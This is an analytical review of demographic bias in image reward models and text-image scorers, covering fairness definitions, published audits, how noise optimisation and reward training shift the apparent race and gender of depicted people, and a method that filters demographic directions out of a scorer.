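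Equal accuracy requires the scorer to agree with people equally often on pairs of pictures from each group. Equal selection requires the same share of each group's pictures to pass a cut-off t:

P(R > t | group = g) = P(R > t | group = h)

Two faulty scorers show how these notions differ. One deducts 0.2 points from every picture of group B. The other makes no deduction but has larger random errors on pictures of group B, perhaps because its raters saw few of them.

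| Notion | Fixed deduction for group B | Larger random errors for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equality | Violated | Met on average, but not in every set |
| Invariance | Violated | Met |
| Equal accuracy | Met | Violated |
| Equal selection | Violated | Violated, except at a cut-off near the average |

If a generator draws one group's faces badly, a perfect scorer will give that group a lower average score, which violates equal selection but not invariance. Invariance matters more for a quality metric, because the lower average correctly reflects a fault in the generator. A developer who filters training data has a reason to want equal selection, because discarding most pictures of a badly drawn group could make the next generator draw that group even worse.

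### How selection widens a small gap

Suppose two groups supply equal numbers of pictures. Their scores follow normal curves with the same spread, and the averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. If someone takes one picture at random from each group, the favoured group's picture scores higher 56% of the time, which is hard to notice by eye. The imbalance grows as the cut-off becomes stricter:

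| Pictures kept | Share from the favoured group | Share from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 54% | 46% |
| Top 10% | 59% | 41% |
| Top 1% | 63% | 37% |
| Top 0.1% | 66% | 34% |

At a score t standard deviations above the overall average, the favoured group's curve is e^(0.2t) times as high as the other's, so the ratio grows with t. If a cutoff kept only about one picture in 1,900, as LAION's smallest aesthetic subset does relative to its largest, the favoured group would make up 67% of the pictures kept.

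Equal averages do not guarantee equal selection either. If one group's scores have the same average but a 10% wider spread, that group makes up about 64% of the top 1%.

Benchmarks usually average the scores of all the pictures, so selection does not widen the gap between groups, but the gap can still distort a comparison. Suppose generators A and B make equally good pictures, but the favoured group appears in 90% of A's and 50% of B's. If the gap is 0.2 standard deviations, A's average will be 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 standard deviations higher. With 10,000 pictures from each generator, the standard error of the difference is about 0.014, so A's lead would be statistically significant.

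### Five scorers and three sets of matched pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP for such gaps, using three existing datasets of counterfactual images. CausalFace has synthetic faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. PAIRS shows people in various professions and surroundings, and SocialCounterfactuals shows people at work.

For *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) wrote captions for 260 occupations, such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor", and had Stable Diffusion generate all the versions of a scene together. The versions shared some of the network's attention maps, which link words to regions of the picture, so the layout stayed similar when the words for race and gender changed. Each scene has a set of 12 pictures, one for each combination of six races and two genders. Howard and colleagues generated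 104,000 candidate sets and kept 7,936, or 95,232 pictures.

Abdel Magid and colleagues scored the pictures against four sets of prompts, none of which specified race or gender. A typical prompt is "A photo of a dishonest person". One set draws on the Stereotype Content Model, a theory that people judge others by warmth and competence, and includes words such as "friendly" and "skilled". Another draws on the ABC model of stereotypes, which covers agency, beliefs and communion, and includes words such as "powerful", "liberal" and "dishonest". The third uses descriptors from an earlier audit of image generators, such as "exotic" and "thug", and the fourth uses occupations. In SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, they used each occupation prompt only with pictures of that occupation.

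For each scorer, dataset and prompt, they fitted a linear regression:

s = β₀ + β₁ρ + β₂γ + β₃(ρ × γ) + ε

Here s is the picture's score, ρ is the subject's race, γ is the subject's gender and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β₁ measures differences between races, β₂ measures the difference between genders, and β₃ measures how much the gender difference varies between races. Abdel Magid and colleagues rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each dataset and scorer. If β₂ averages over the races and is 0.3 for "nurse", pictures of women score 0.3 standard deviations higher than pictures of men. Under a common way of coding the variables, β₂ would instead describe the gender difference for only one reference race.

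They also ranked the pictures within each counterfactual set, with 1 for the highest score, and averaged the ranks for each race over both genders and all the sets. In sets of 12, a scorer that favored no race would give every race an average rank of about 6.5. Ranking uses the matching that the regression ignores, because it compares each picture only with the others in its set. But it ignores the size of the differences between scores, so a race whose pictures always score highest by a thousandth of a point gets the same average rank as one whose pictures always score highest by a wide margin.

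### What the scores showed

HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest across the datasets and prompts. They also ranked White men above White women. The order was the same for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". PickScore and CLIP showed smaller racial differences, and CLIP generally ranked Black subjects last. In all three datasets, VQAScore ranked White subjects above Black subjects for positive prompts and below them for negative ones.

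On average across the five scorers, occupations made up 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps and 23.4 of the 30 prompts whose gender gap varied most by race. This pattern was strongest for CausalFace's bare faces and weaker for SocialCounterfactuals, where a uniform or workplace often indicates the job.

These counts may partly reflect how many occupations were on the list. The two psychological models contribute only 39 different adjectives. If the test used all 260 of Howard and colleagues' occupations, a random draw of 30 from the combined list would contain about 26 occupations. The descriptors would lower this figure somewhat, but 27.4 may still be close to what chance would produce.

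The direction of the gaps is better evidence of stereotyping. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared β₂ for each occupation with the share of women in that occupation according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The scorers tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation. Receptionist and handyman were among the jobs with large gaps. However, the scorers still rated men higher for a substantial number of jobs with a female majority, while the reverse did not happen for jobs with a male majority.

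Among the other prompts, Abdel Magid and colleagues found large gender gaps for words that suggest submission or threat, such as "meek", "dominated" and "terrorist", particularly in SocialCounterfactuals. In that dataset, words about political and religious outlook produced some of the largest gaps between races.

### Whether the gaps are bias

The matched pictures are imperfect counterfactuals because, as Abdel Magid and colleagues note, they also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and backgrounds. If a generator was trained on more White faces and draws them more cleanly, a good scorer should give those pictures higher scores. Human ratings of each picture's quality would help to test this, but the study has none. It therefore tests counterfactual equality on imperfect matches, not invariance. Attractiveness could also affect the scores, since Mannering and colleagues found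 that most preference models favour attractive faces.

Howard and colleagues kept only sets in which CLIP could recognise the intended race and gender in enough of the pictures. This filter raised the share of pictures that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5% in a manual check, but it also favours pictures with pronounced racial and gender cues. CLIP is one of the five scorers, and PickScore and HPS are built on it, so the gaps could be larger on these pictures than on ordinary ones.

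VQAScore's reversal is much harder to explain by rendering. Suppose a picture's score is the sum of its fit to the prompt, m, and an amount d for how well the generator drew it. For pictures w and b of a White and a Black subject, the gap for one prompt is

R(w, p) − R(b, p) = m(w, p) − m(b, p) + d(w) − d(b)

Subtracting the gap for a negative prompt from the gap for a positive one removes d(w) − d(b), since the pictures are the same for both prompts, and leaves only the differences in fit. A cleaner rendering could make VQAScore give higher scores to White subjects for every prompt, but it could not also make VQAScore give higher scores to Black subjects when the word changes from "honest" to "dishonest".

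Facial expression is a possible exception. If the generator drew Black subjects with fewer smiles, "unfriendly" might fit those pictures better, and the stereotype would then come from the generator. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because VQAScore's order reversed in all three datasets and many of the words describe traits with no visible sign. A portrait can't show whether someone is dishonest, so a scorer that rates "dishonest" as more likely for one race is applying a stereotype.

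HPS and ImageReward keep the same order whatever the prompt. Either a rendering difference or a direct preference for White faces would produce this pattern, and we cannot distinguish between them using the scores alone.

A second audit, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), makes the first result look less general. It used the generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of 42 actions, seven ethnic groups and several gender terms. It then scored the pictures against prompts that left out the attribute under test, such as "A person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen".

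| Scorer | Men's average minus women's, in standard deviations | Highest-scoring ethnic group | Lowest-scoring ethnic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | White | Indian |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | Middle Eastern | White |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | Latino | Black |
| PickScore | −0.12 | East Asian | Indian |

Neither version of HPS ranks White subjects first, and HPSv2.0 ranks them last. Cai and colleagues convert each scorer's averages into shares that add up to 100%, and under HPSv2.0 the Middle Eastern group gets 17.4% and the White group 10.1%. Working backwards from these shares gives a nontrivial gap of roughly half a standard deviation. The two audits used different pictures and prompts, and either could explain why the order changed. The finding that HPS ranks White subjects highest therefore holds for the three datasets Abdel Magid and colleagues used, but not for HPS in general.

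The gender results also depend on the model version. HPSv2.0 strongly favours men and HPSv2.1 slightly favours women, so a result labelled only "HPS" could reflect a bias in either direction.

Cai and colleagues attribute the gender preferences to the raters. In the data behind HPSv2.0, people more often preferred pictures of men for 18 of 26 actions, while in the data behind PickScore they more often preferred pictures of women for 11 of 18. These counts are weak evidence for that explanation, because if each action were equally likely to go either way, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% and 48% of the time, respectively.

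Their training experiment is more convincing. They built 2.94 million pairs of pictures showing the same action and ethnicity but different genders, then trained one reward model with the man always labelled as the winner and another with the woman. The first favoured men by 1.53 standard deviations, and the second favoured women by 0.74. Reward models can clearly learn a gender preference from their training data, although real preference data is far less one-sided.

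In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Mingyang Xu (2026) lightened or darkened only the skin in 210 photographs of real faces and 54 faces made by Stable Diffusion XL. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor gave higher scores to darker skin on the generated faces. Choosing the version it scored highest out of four made the average skin tone darker by 26.1 degrees on a scale dermatologists use, or about one step of the six-step Fitzpatrick classification. On the real faces, the shift was 0.2 degrees and not statistically significant. Choosing by HPSv2 score shifted skin tone 14.3 degrees darker on generated faces but 4.3 degrees lighter on real ones.

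On the real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore generally gave the unedited photograph a higher score than versions with lighter or darker skin. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the score about as much, so these two scorers seem to react mainly to the editing rather than to skin tone.

Xu says the study neither confirms nor refutes Abdel Magid and colleagues' findings, because changing a face's skin tone does not change its race. Abdel Magid and colleagues had also rejected skin tone as a stand-in for race, partly because it depends so much on a generator's lighting. But all of their scoring results come from synthetic pictures, and Xu's results are a good reason to repeat the tests on photographs before treating any ranking of races by score as established.

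### Significance and size

Abdel Magid and colleagues treat a coefficient as a systematic difference if p is below 0.05. With enough pictures, even a tiny gap is significant by this standard. In a comparison of men and women across all 95,232 pictures, the standard error would be about 0.0065 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.013 standard deviations would count as significant. That gap would raise the favoured group's share of the top 1% only from 50% to about 51%. A single occupation has about 366 pictures on average, so the gap has to reach about 0.2 standard deviations to be significant, which is large enough to matter for selection.

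The number of tests is also a problem. Five scorers, three datasets and dozens of prompts produce hundreds of coefficients, and about one in twenty would appear significant by chance even if no scorer were biased. In Xu's study, for example, the LAION predictor seemed to respond differently to changes in skin lightness on East Asian and Indian faces (p = 0.014). But that was the largest of 21 possible contrasts between seven groups, and a test of all the groups together gave p = 0.422. Patterns that recur across datasets, such as VQAScore's reversal, are hard to explain by chance, so they deserve more weight than any single coefficient.

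A small difference in raw score can also be a meaningful one, because scorers use different scales. Xu calls HPSv2's response to skin lightness on real faces negligible because its directional part is only 0.0022 points, against 0.032 for the LAION predictor. But the improved Stable Diffusion that Wu and colleagues tested with HPSv2 gained only 0.0054 points on animation prompts, so 0.0022 is about 40% of a difference that researchers reported as progress. Dividing each gap by the spread of scores for the same prompt, as in the selection example above, would make such comparisons fair.

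The rescaling in the regression only partly achieves this, because it is applied to a whole dataset at once. If scores also vary from prompt to prompt, that variation increases the standard deviation, so every gap looks smaller than it would among pictures for one prompt.

Measures of selection also need a chance baseline. Howard and colleagues had six vision-language models each retrieve the 12 best-matching pictures for a neutral prompt such as "A construction worker". They measured skew as the logarithm of the most over-represented group's share divided by its fair share, and found significant skew in all six models. But random retrieval produces skew too. If 12 pictures are drawn at random from 12 equally large groups, some group appears at least three times in about 69% of draws, which gives a skew of at least ln 3, or about 1.1.

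### Whether a score should follow real occupations

Most nurses in the United States are women, so when a prompt asks for a nurse without mentioning gender, a higher score for a picture of a woman could be defended as realism. This defense is strongest for images that show only a face, like those in CausalFace. A woman's face is more likely than a man's to belong to a nurse, so a scorer that estimates how probable the caption is should use that information.

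The defence is much weaker when the picture shows the job. A man in scrubs taking a patient's blood pressure fully matches "a photo of a nurse", and his gender doesn't make the match worse. The gaps shrank in SocialCounterfactuals, which fits this account, but some remained.

Realism is also a property of a collection of pictures, not of one picture. Suppose 80% of the people in some occupation are women, a generator already draws women 80% of the time, and a scorer favours them by 0.2 standard deviations. The top-scoring 1% of pictures will then be about 87% women, and a stricter cut-off will raise this share further. A scorer that favours the majority therefore exaggerates real shares. Someone who wants realistic shares has to measure them directly in the output.

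The scorers rate men higher for many jobs that mostly women hold, so their scores do not follow American employment. Even scores that matched American employment perfectly would be wrong for many users, since the mix of men and women in an occupation differs between countries.

Cai and colleagues use equal shares of men and women as a baseline for finding systematic preferences, and they say that the real proportions may differ. This does not imply that every occupation ought to have equal numbers of men and women. The case for a gap of zero is simpler for a score of prompt match, because the prompt leaves gender open and both pictures meet it. A prompt such as "a typical American nurse" would change this, because it asks for what is common.

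### Fairness to the people who write and judge

Besides being unfair to the people in images, a reward model can be unfair to the people who judge outputs, by predicting one group's preferences better than another's, or to the people who write texts, by giving one group's writing lower scores. These problems need separate tests. For example, if Black and White raters both prefer White faces, a reward model can predict both groups' preferences equally well and still rank images of Black people lower.

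Research on raters and writers mostly concerns text. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine text reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world rated answers from language models and described themselves in a survey. For each group, they computed the share of answer pairs on which the reward model and the person preferred the same answer. They then took the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement:

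| Attribute | Largest gap in agreement between groups, across the nine models |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |

The rows are not directly comparable. Religion has more categories than gender, and some of them are small, so the gap between its highest and lowest groups tends to be larger by chance. One model has a gap of 10.1 points for religion that is not significant (p = 0.22), while another has a gap of 5.8 points for ethnicity that is highly significant. A gap in agreement also doesn't prove that a model neglects a group, because each person judged answers to their own questions, and some groups may have chosen between answers that were harder to tell apart.

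Li and colleagues also had models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and compared the average scores. Answers from a non-binary perspective averaged −6.02, against −5.57 for men and −5.47 for women. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33 and Buddhist ones −7.23. Because language models wrote the answers, this tests how the scorer treats their idea of each group, which may be a caricature; testing how it treats the groups themselves would require answers written by their members.

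Song and colleagues used eight reward models to score real abstracts of research papers, 2,000 from each of eight fields, such as physics and economics. Each abstract was scored as a response to a request to write an abstract for that paper's title. The study treated the fields as social groups and assumed that expert abstracts are equally good in all of them. Every reward model's average scores differed significantly between fields.

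This finding is less damaging than it seems. The prompts differ between fields, so a gap between physics and economics may come entirely from the free constant. The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret. Song and colleagues divide the largest gap by the model's average score, which gives values from 9.8% to 263%, but adding a constant to every score would change these percentages without changing any preference. A better measure is the share of the variation in scores that the field explains. Their test statistics imply that this share is about 3% for the model with the smallest differences and 18% for the one with the largest.

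Other work suggests that the pattern is not specific to one model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the opinions that text reward models favour with those of different social groups. The overall level of agreement depended on the model, but the relative agreement with different groups was consistent across models. One possible reason, given by Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz in *SharedRep-RLHF*, is that a single reward model trained on all raters' choices tends to favour the dominant groups among them.

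Correcting such gaps can reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models to give similar scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. For the larger model, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but accuracy on ordinary tests also fell, from 91.6% to 81.8% on chat and from 94.5% to 86.1% on reasoning. They note that without the penalty, the best solution would be to give every answer the same score, which would treat groups equally but make the scores useless. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead builds fairness constraints into the original training, and its analysis also finds a trade-off with accuracy.

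Image scorers need both kinds of test, because the choice of raters can affect the scores given to pictures of different people. If women rate pictures of men as less beautiful, as Valuch and colleagues found, adding more women to a group of raters could make a scorer represent women's preferences better but also lower the scores it gives to pictures of men.

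## How optimising a score changes the people in the images

A scorer that gives White faces slightly higher scores can affect a fixed set of pictures only by influencing which ones developers keep. Optimisation changes the picture itself whenever that would raise the score, and this can change the person in it. Mannering and colleagues found that optimisation made faces more attractive even though the prompt asked for unattractive ones. It can also leave people wearing less, or change their apparent race or gender.

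### Noise optimisation, step by step

Noise optimisation keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the random numbers from which it makes a picture. In *ReNO*, the procedure that Mannering and colleagues used, one round has four steps:

1. The generator G turns the noise ε and the prompt p into a picture.
2. The reward model R scores the picture.
3. The program computes the gradient, which gives, for each number in the noise, how much the score would rise or fall if that number increased slightly.
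4. The program shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that raises the score.

ReNO normally repeats this 50 times and keeps the highest-scoring picture it made along the way. Written as a formula, round t is:

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + η × ∇[K(ε(t)) + λ × R(G(ε(t), p), p)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noise, η is the step size, and λ is the scorer's weight. The term K keeps the length of the noise vector realistic. A vector of d random numbers nearly always has a length close to √d, and K is highest at almost exactly that length. For the generator SD-Turbo, d is 16,384, so the length stays near 128. But K restrains only the length, so the noise can still take on patterns that a random draw would practically never produce.

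The gradient has to pass back through the whole generator. With dozens of denoising steps, it tends to vanish or explode, and earlier methods took 10 to 40 minutes per image. ReNO therefore uses one-step generators, which developers train to imitate slower ones, and takes only 20 to 50 seconds. By default, it combines four scorers (CLIP, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward) to reduce the effect of any one scorer's flaws.

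In a user study, raters preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo in 77% of comparisons. Any change in the people shown is easy to miss, because it comes in a picture that raters usually consider better.

Optimising a picture's score shows an auditor which way the scorer pushes the picture. *ReNO* illustrates this with a simple reward for one colour. The car in the picture took on the colour first, then the background did. If an auditor replaces the colour reward with PickScore, any change in the picture is either something PickScore rewards or something that accompanies what it rewards. This can reveal differences that a test on matched pictures would miss, because such a test can only find differences that someone thought to build into the pictures.

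The generator also influences the result. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the noise is

∇ε R = Jᵀ × ∇x R

where ∇x R is the change to the picture x that would raise the score fastest, and J describes how the picture responds to changes in the noise. A scorer's push therefore shows up only in ways the generator can easily draw. Running several scorers on the same generator from the same starting noise helps to isolate what each scorer contributes. So does making λ negative, which lowers the score instead of raising it.

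### Ordinary prompts and sexualised pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues ran this procedure for 100 rounds with five scorers, one at a time, on three one-step generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. They left out VQAScore and added the LAION-Aesthetics predictor. To test for sexualised content, they combined two genders, six races and 35 everyday situations into prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". Some prompts omit the race, the situation or both, for a total of 504.

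They measured the outcome in two ways. A classifier from the company Freepik sorted each picture into neutral, low, medium or high, and anything other than neutral counted as unsafe. They also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, using the areas that a segmentation program marked out:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair)

Face skin appears only in the denominator, so a close-up portrait does not count as exposure.

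Optimising PickScore had the largest effect. It raised the share of pictures flagged as unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and increased skin exposure 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest single increase, 25 points, came from PickScore with PixArt-α. The example pictures include nudity and sexualised poses, although neither appears in the prompts.

A rating of "low" was enough for an image to count towards the 19 points, so they do not all represent nudity. The classifier may also flag a woman more readily than a man who shows the same amount of skin, and Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers encode subjective judgements. Skin exposure, which does not depend on those judgements, shows a similar gap.

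PickScore's training data is a plausible cause. Volunteers typed their own prompts and clicked on the images they liked, and an earlier study that Abdel Magid co-wrote found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. ImageReward's raters were told to count harmful content against an image, but optimising SD-Turbo for ImageReward also raised the unsafe rate more for women than for men, so such instructions do not reliably prevent the problem. Nobody has tested whether the training data is the cause by retraining PickScore on cleaner data.

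### Finding pictures to start from

In the second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether optimisation changes a person's apparent race or gender when the prompt specifies neither. They needed starting pictures of many different people, which generators seldom produce for a prompt like "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", so they searched for noise that would produce them.

They first used FLUX.1-dev, a separate generator, to make three reference pictures for each combination of four races, two genders and 15 occupations, with prompts that named the race, gender and occupation. They then adjusted the noise of the one-step generator until its picture resembled the references, as judged by CLIP. This search also favoured pictures that matched texts such as "Black female doctor" and did not match texts such as those naming the opposite gender. It ran for 200 rounds with a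 prompt that named the gender, then 200 with the general prompt, because starting with the general prompt often failed.

The search often failed anyway. An even split of the final 1,800 pictures would have given 450 to each race, but the classifier labelled 1,114 of them White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino.

That classifier is also built on CLIP. For each combination of race and gender, Abdel Magid and colleagues averaged the CLIP embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender. They then gave each generated picture the label of the closest average, both before and after optimisation.

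### Who became whom

The best-known figures from the study concern the pictures of non-White people. After optimisation, the classifier labelled 76.1% of them White with ImageReward, 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP. These are plain averages of the Asian, Black and Latino groups, so the 78 Latino pictures count as much as the 461 Black ones. They also leave out the pictures that started as White, which could have changed too. The counts that Abdel Magid and colleagues publish make it possible to work out the White share of all 1,800 pictures, which was 62% at the start:

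| Scorer | Non-White to White, score raised | Non-White to White, score lowered | White share of all pictures, score raised | White share of all pictures, score lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 25.4% | 95% | 52% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 30.4% | 90% | 63% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 13.9% | 67% | 60% |
| PickScore | 21.0% | 23.6% | 54% | 63% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 19.9% | 27.4% | 44% | 66% |
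| Control | 19.6% | 10.5% | 61% | 62% |

The control replaces the scorer with a formula that was not fitted to any human judgements or training images. This should show how much of the change comes from the optimisation itself.

Optimising images turned almost the whole set White with only two of the five scorers, HPS and ImageReward. These were also the two that ranked White subjects highest when the same team scored fixed pictures. With PickScore, 16% of the White pictures became Black, compared with 2% in the control run. With the aesthetics predictor, more than a third of the White pictures changed label, mostly to Asian or Black. With CLIP, the overall White share changed by only 5 points, because some White pictures changed label as well.

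General measures of variety would not have detected this. *ReNO* reports that images generated from the same prompt became less alike after optimisation. With SD-Turbo, their average similarity fell from 0.770 to 0.712, as measured by DINO, a network that compares images. That test used other prompts and all four scorers together, but this kind of similarity would fall whenever poses and backgrounds varied more, even if every person were White.

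### What the control runs can and cannot rule out

The control reward is described in two opposite ways in the paper. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG does, and measures how much fine detail they contain. In the main text, the reward rises with fine detail, but the supplement defines it as one minus that amount, so it falls as detail increases. The study includes runs in both directions, though, and neither changed the White share by more than about one percentage point.

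A more serious doubt is that almost any disturbance might turn the people in the starting pictures White, if the generator draws mostly White people by default. It took 400 rounds of searching to find noise that produces, say, a Latino firefighter from a general prompt. In the control, about a fifth of the non-White pictures became White, which suggests that disturbance alone has some effect. The control probably understates that effect, though, because changing fine detail disturbs a face much less than changing the content of the picture does.

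The runs with the sign reversed are a better comparison, since they use the same scorer with the same weight. Lowering the HPS score still turned 25% of the non-White pictures White, which may well be a return to the default. But it also moved 31% of the White pictures out of that category, against 5% in the control run, and a return to a mostly White default cannot explain that. ImageReward gives weaker evidence, because lowering its score moved only 14% of the White pictures. Still, the gap between White shares of 90% and 63% shows that it matters whether the score is raised or lowered.

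Another worry is that CLIP is used at every stage. One CLIP model guided the search for starting pictures, a different one assigned the race labels, and PickScore and HPS are fine-tuned CLIP models. Optimisation could in principle shift a picture in ways that CLIP classifies as "White" and people would not. The results count against this as the main explanation. ImageReward, which builds on BLIP instead of CLIP, shows nearly as strong a drift as HPS, while PickScore, which is based on CLIP like HPS, shows none. The people in the sample pictures also visibly change.

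Abdel Magid and colleagues do not report having human raters check the race labels. The classifier was trained on portraits but used on images of people in kitchens and hospitals. Lighting could also have affected its labels, since optimising for a scorer that rewards brighter pictures may lighten skin. Lowering a score can also spoil a picture enough to confuse any classifier. The direction of the HPS and ImageReward results is hard to dismiss, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

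Comparisons between scorers are less secure still. The study used ReNO's weights (λ), which partly make up for the different scales of the scores: 5.0 for HPS, 1.0 for ImageReward, 0.1 for the aesthetics predictor, 0.05 for PickScore and 0.01 for CLIP. The procedure also caps the size of the gradient. Neither step guarantees that all the scores are optimised equally strongly, so CLIP's small effect may partly reflect its small weight. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of a scorer with its own reversed run. The results also don't show that ReNO's default combination would turn people White, because the scorers in it push images in different directions and the study tested each of them alone.

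The gender results are harder to interpret. More than 39% of the pictures labelled female became male with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP. These shares cover only one direction, and a scorer that changed gender at random would also turn many women into men. The prompts may not have been neutral either. Eight of the 15 contain a slot for "his" or "her", as in "driving {} car", and it is unclear from the supplement how the slot was filled. If the pronoun matched the starting picture, ImageReward turned women into men even where the prompt said "her". With HPSv2.1, Mannering and colleagues saw mostly changes from male to female, so optimisation does not always favour men.

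### Training video generators on image scores

Noise optimisation changes one picture at a time, whereas training changes the generator's weights and so affects everything it makes afterwards. Cai and colleagues tested this with video by training separate copies of a fast generator derived from VideoCrafter2, each to raise its frames' scores on HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 or PickScore.

Each version then made ten videos for each of 42 prompts about "a person" doing something, and for variants that named one of seven ethnic groups. Three vision-language models labelled the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames per video. For 400 of the videos, the models' labels correlated with human judgements at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. The noise experiments had no such human check.

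For gender, Cai and colleagues report the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. Adding one and halving the result gives the share of men. For ethnicity, they subtract from each group's share the share it would have if all groups were equal. Their definition uses seven groups, but the published figures add up only if they counted just the groups that appeared, which was four before training and two after training on HPSv2.0. As a result, the score for White people appears to fall from 0.64 to 0.37 with HPSv2.0 when their share hardly moved. Undoing the subtraction gives whole numbers of videos out of 420, which suggests that this reading is right:

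| Version | Men, when the prompt names only ethnicity | White people, out of 420 videos | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 374 | 34 Middle Eastern, 7 East Asian, 5 Black |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% | 364 | 56 Middle Eastern |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% | 390 | 30 Middle Eastern |
| PickScore | 69% | 371 | 36 Middle Eastern, 8 Black, 3 Latino, 2 East Asian |

The gender shifts are large and match the same scorers' preferences on fixed pictures, where HPSv2.0 favoured men and the other two slightly favoured women. Training on a biased scorer can therefore make the output more balanced if the scorer's bias is opposite to the generator's. Calling the result fair would be odd, though, because the balance depends on two errors that happen to offset each other.

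The strength of a reward model's preference on fixed pictures is a poor guide to how much training on it changes the share of men. Cai and colleagues also trained copies on their two deliberately one-sided reward models. The one that favoured women had a preference on fixed pictures more than seven times as strong as HPSv2.1's, but it lowered the share of men only to 65%. The one that favoured men raised the share to 98%. Training on HPSv2.1 coincided with a drop of 29 points, even though its preference was only 0.10 standard deviations, which an auditor might have dismissed as small.

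Some of the drop may have other causes. A generator that draws 90% men has much more room to move down than up, and the study has no run with a reward unrelated to people. T2V-Turbo is a published video generator whose developers trained it on HPSv2.1 and two models that match video to text. According to Cai and colleagues, it draws men 92% of the time, up from 88% for the generator it was built on. The share of men therefore fell a lot in one case and rose slightly in the other with the same scorer, so a scorer's effect depends on the other rewards and the rest of the training.

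The share of videos showing White people did not rise much, but it was already so high that it hardly could have. Optimising for either version of HPS eliminated the 12 videos of Black and East Asian people, though with so few videos, another set of random seeds might have kept a few.

Cai and colleagues also found that a person's apparent identity became more consistent within each video. Before training, the gender label stayed the same across all sampled frames in 88.5% of videos, and training with HPSv2.0 raised this to 98.3%. They describe this as making bias more persistent. But it is a defect when a person's gender changes halfway through a clip, so the added consistency is an improvement. The harm comes from which people appear across the whole set of videos.

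### Removing demographic directions from the scorer

One response is to repair the scorer before anyone optimises it. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, does this for reward models built on CLIP. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, learns which directions in the scorer's image features predict perceived race and gender. The method then removes those directions before the scorer computes its score. For one direction u of length 1, the filtered features are:

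f′ = f − (u·f)u

The probe is trained once, and after that the training of the generator needs no demographic labels.

The paper tested the filter on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, both of which denoise in many steps. Without the filter, training on the scores narrowed the range of people in the pictures, so the problem is not confined to one-step generators. The filter restored most of the lost race and gender entropy without much loss in other scorers' ratings or in how well the pictures matched their prompts.

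Entropy measures how evenly people are spread over the groups. For two groups it is 1 bit at an even split, 0.47 at 90 to 10 and 0.24 at 96 to 4. If training had moved a generator from 90% men to 96%, recovering all the lost entropy would bring it back to 90%. The filter can keep a scorer from increasing a generator's imbalance, but it doesn't correct the imbalance that was there before training.

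*FairImagen* (2025) instead removes similar directions from the prompt embedding, which can address the generator's tendencies but does not change the scorer. Filtering the scorer is attractive because it works on an existing scorer, unlike the training constraints in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*.

It also has a cost that follows from the formula. In a scorer like PickScore, the score is essentially the product of the image features f and the text features t, so the filter removes exactly this amount:

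f·t − f′·t = (u·f)(u·t)

Suppose u is the direction for gender, with u·f equal to 0.3 for a picture of a woman and −0.3 for a matching picture of a man. If the word "nurse" gives u·t = 0.1, the woman's picture scores 0.06 higher because of a stereotype, and the filter rightly removes that difference. If the prompt is "a female nurse" and u·t is 0.4, the filter also removes a 0.24 difference that distinguishes a correct picture from a wrong one. An average over many prompts could hide this loss, since most prompts name no group. Developers would have to switch the filter off whenever a prompt names one.

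## What an audit should measure before a score is relied on

An audit can only test a specific claim about a scorer, not its general validity, because the same scorer can be good enough for one decision and misleading for another. The claim has to identify the generators, the prompts, the people whose judgement counts and the decision that depends on the score. For example, a company might claim that HPSv3 ranks six named generators as its adult customers in Brazil would, on 1,000 prompts from its own app, and that the ranking is reliable enough to decide which generator to license.

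Changing any part of the claim can change the audit's result. HPSv3 might pass for ordinary requests but, given what Guo and colleagues found, fail for an illustrator who often wants blurred or ugly pictures. It might rank the six generators correctly and still be poor at picking the best of 100 pictures from one of them. If one of the six was trained on HPSv3, results from the other five are little evidence of how well HPSv3 scores that one.

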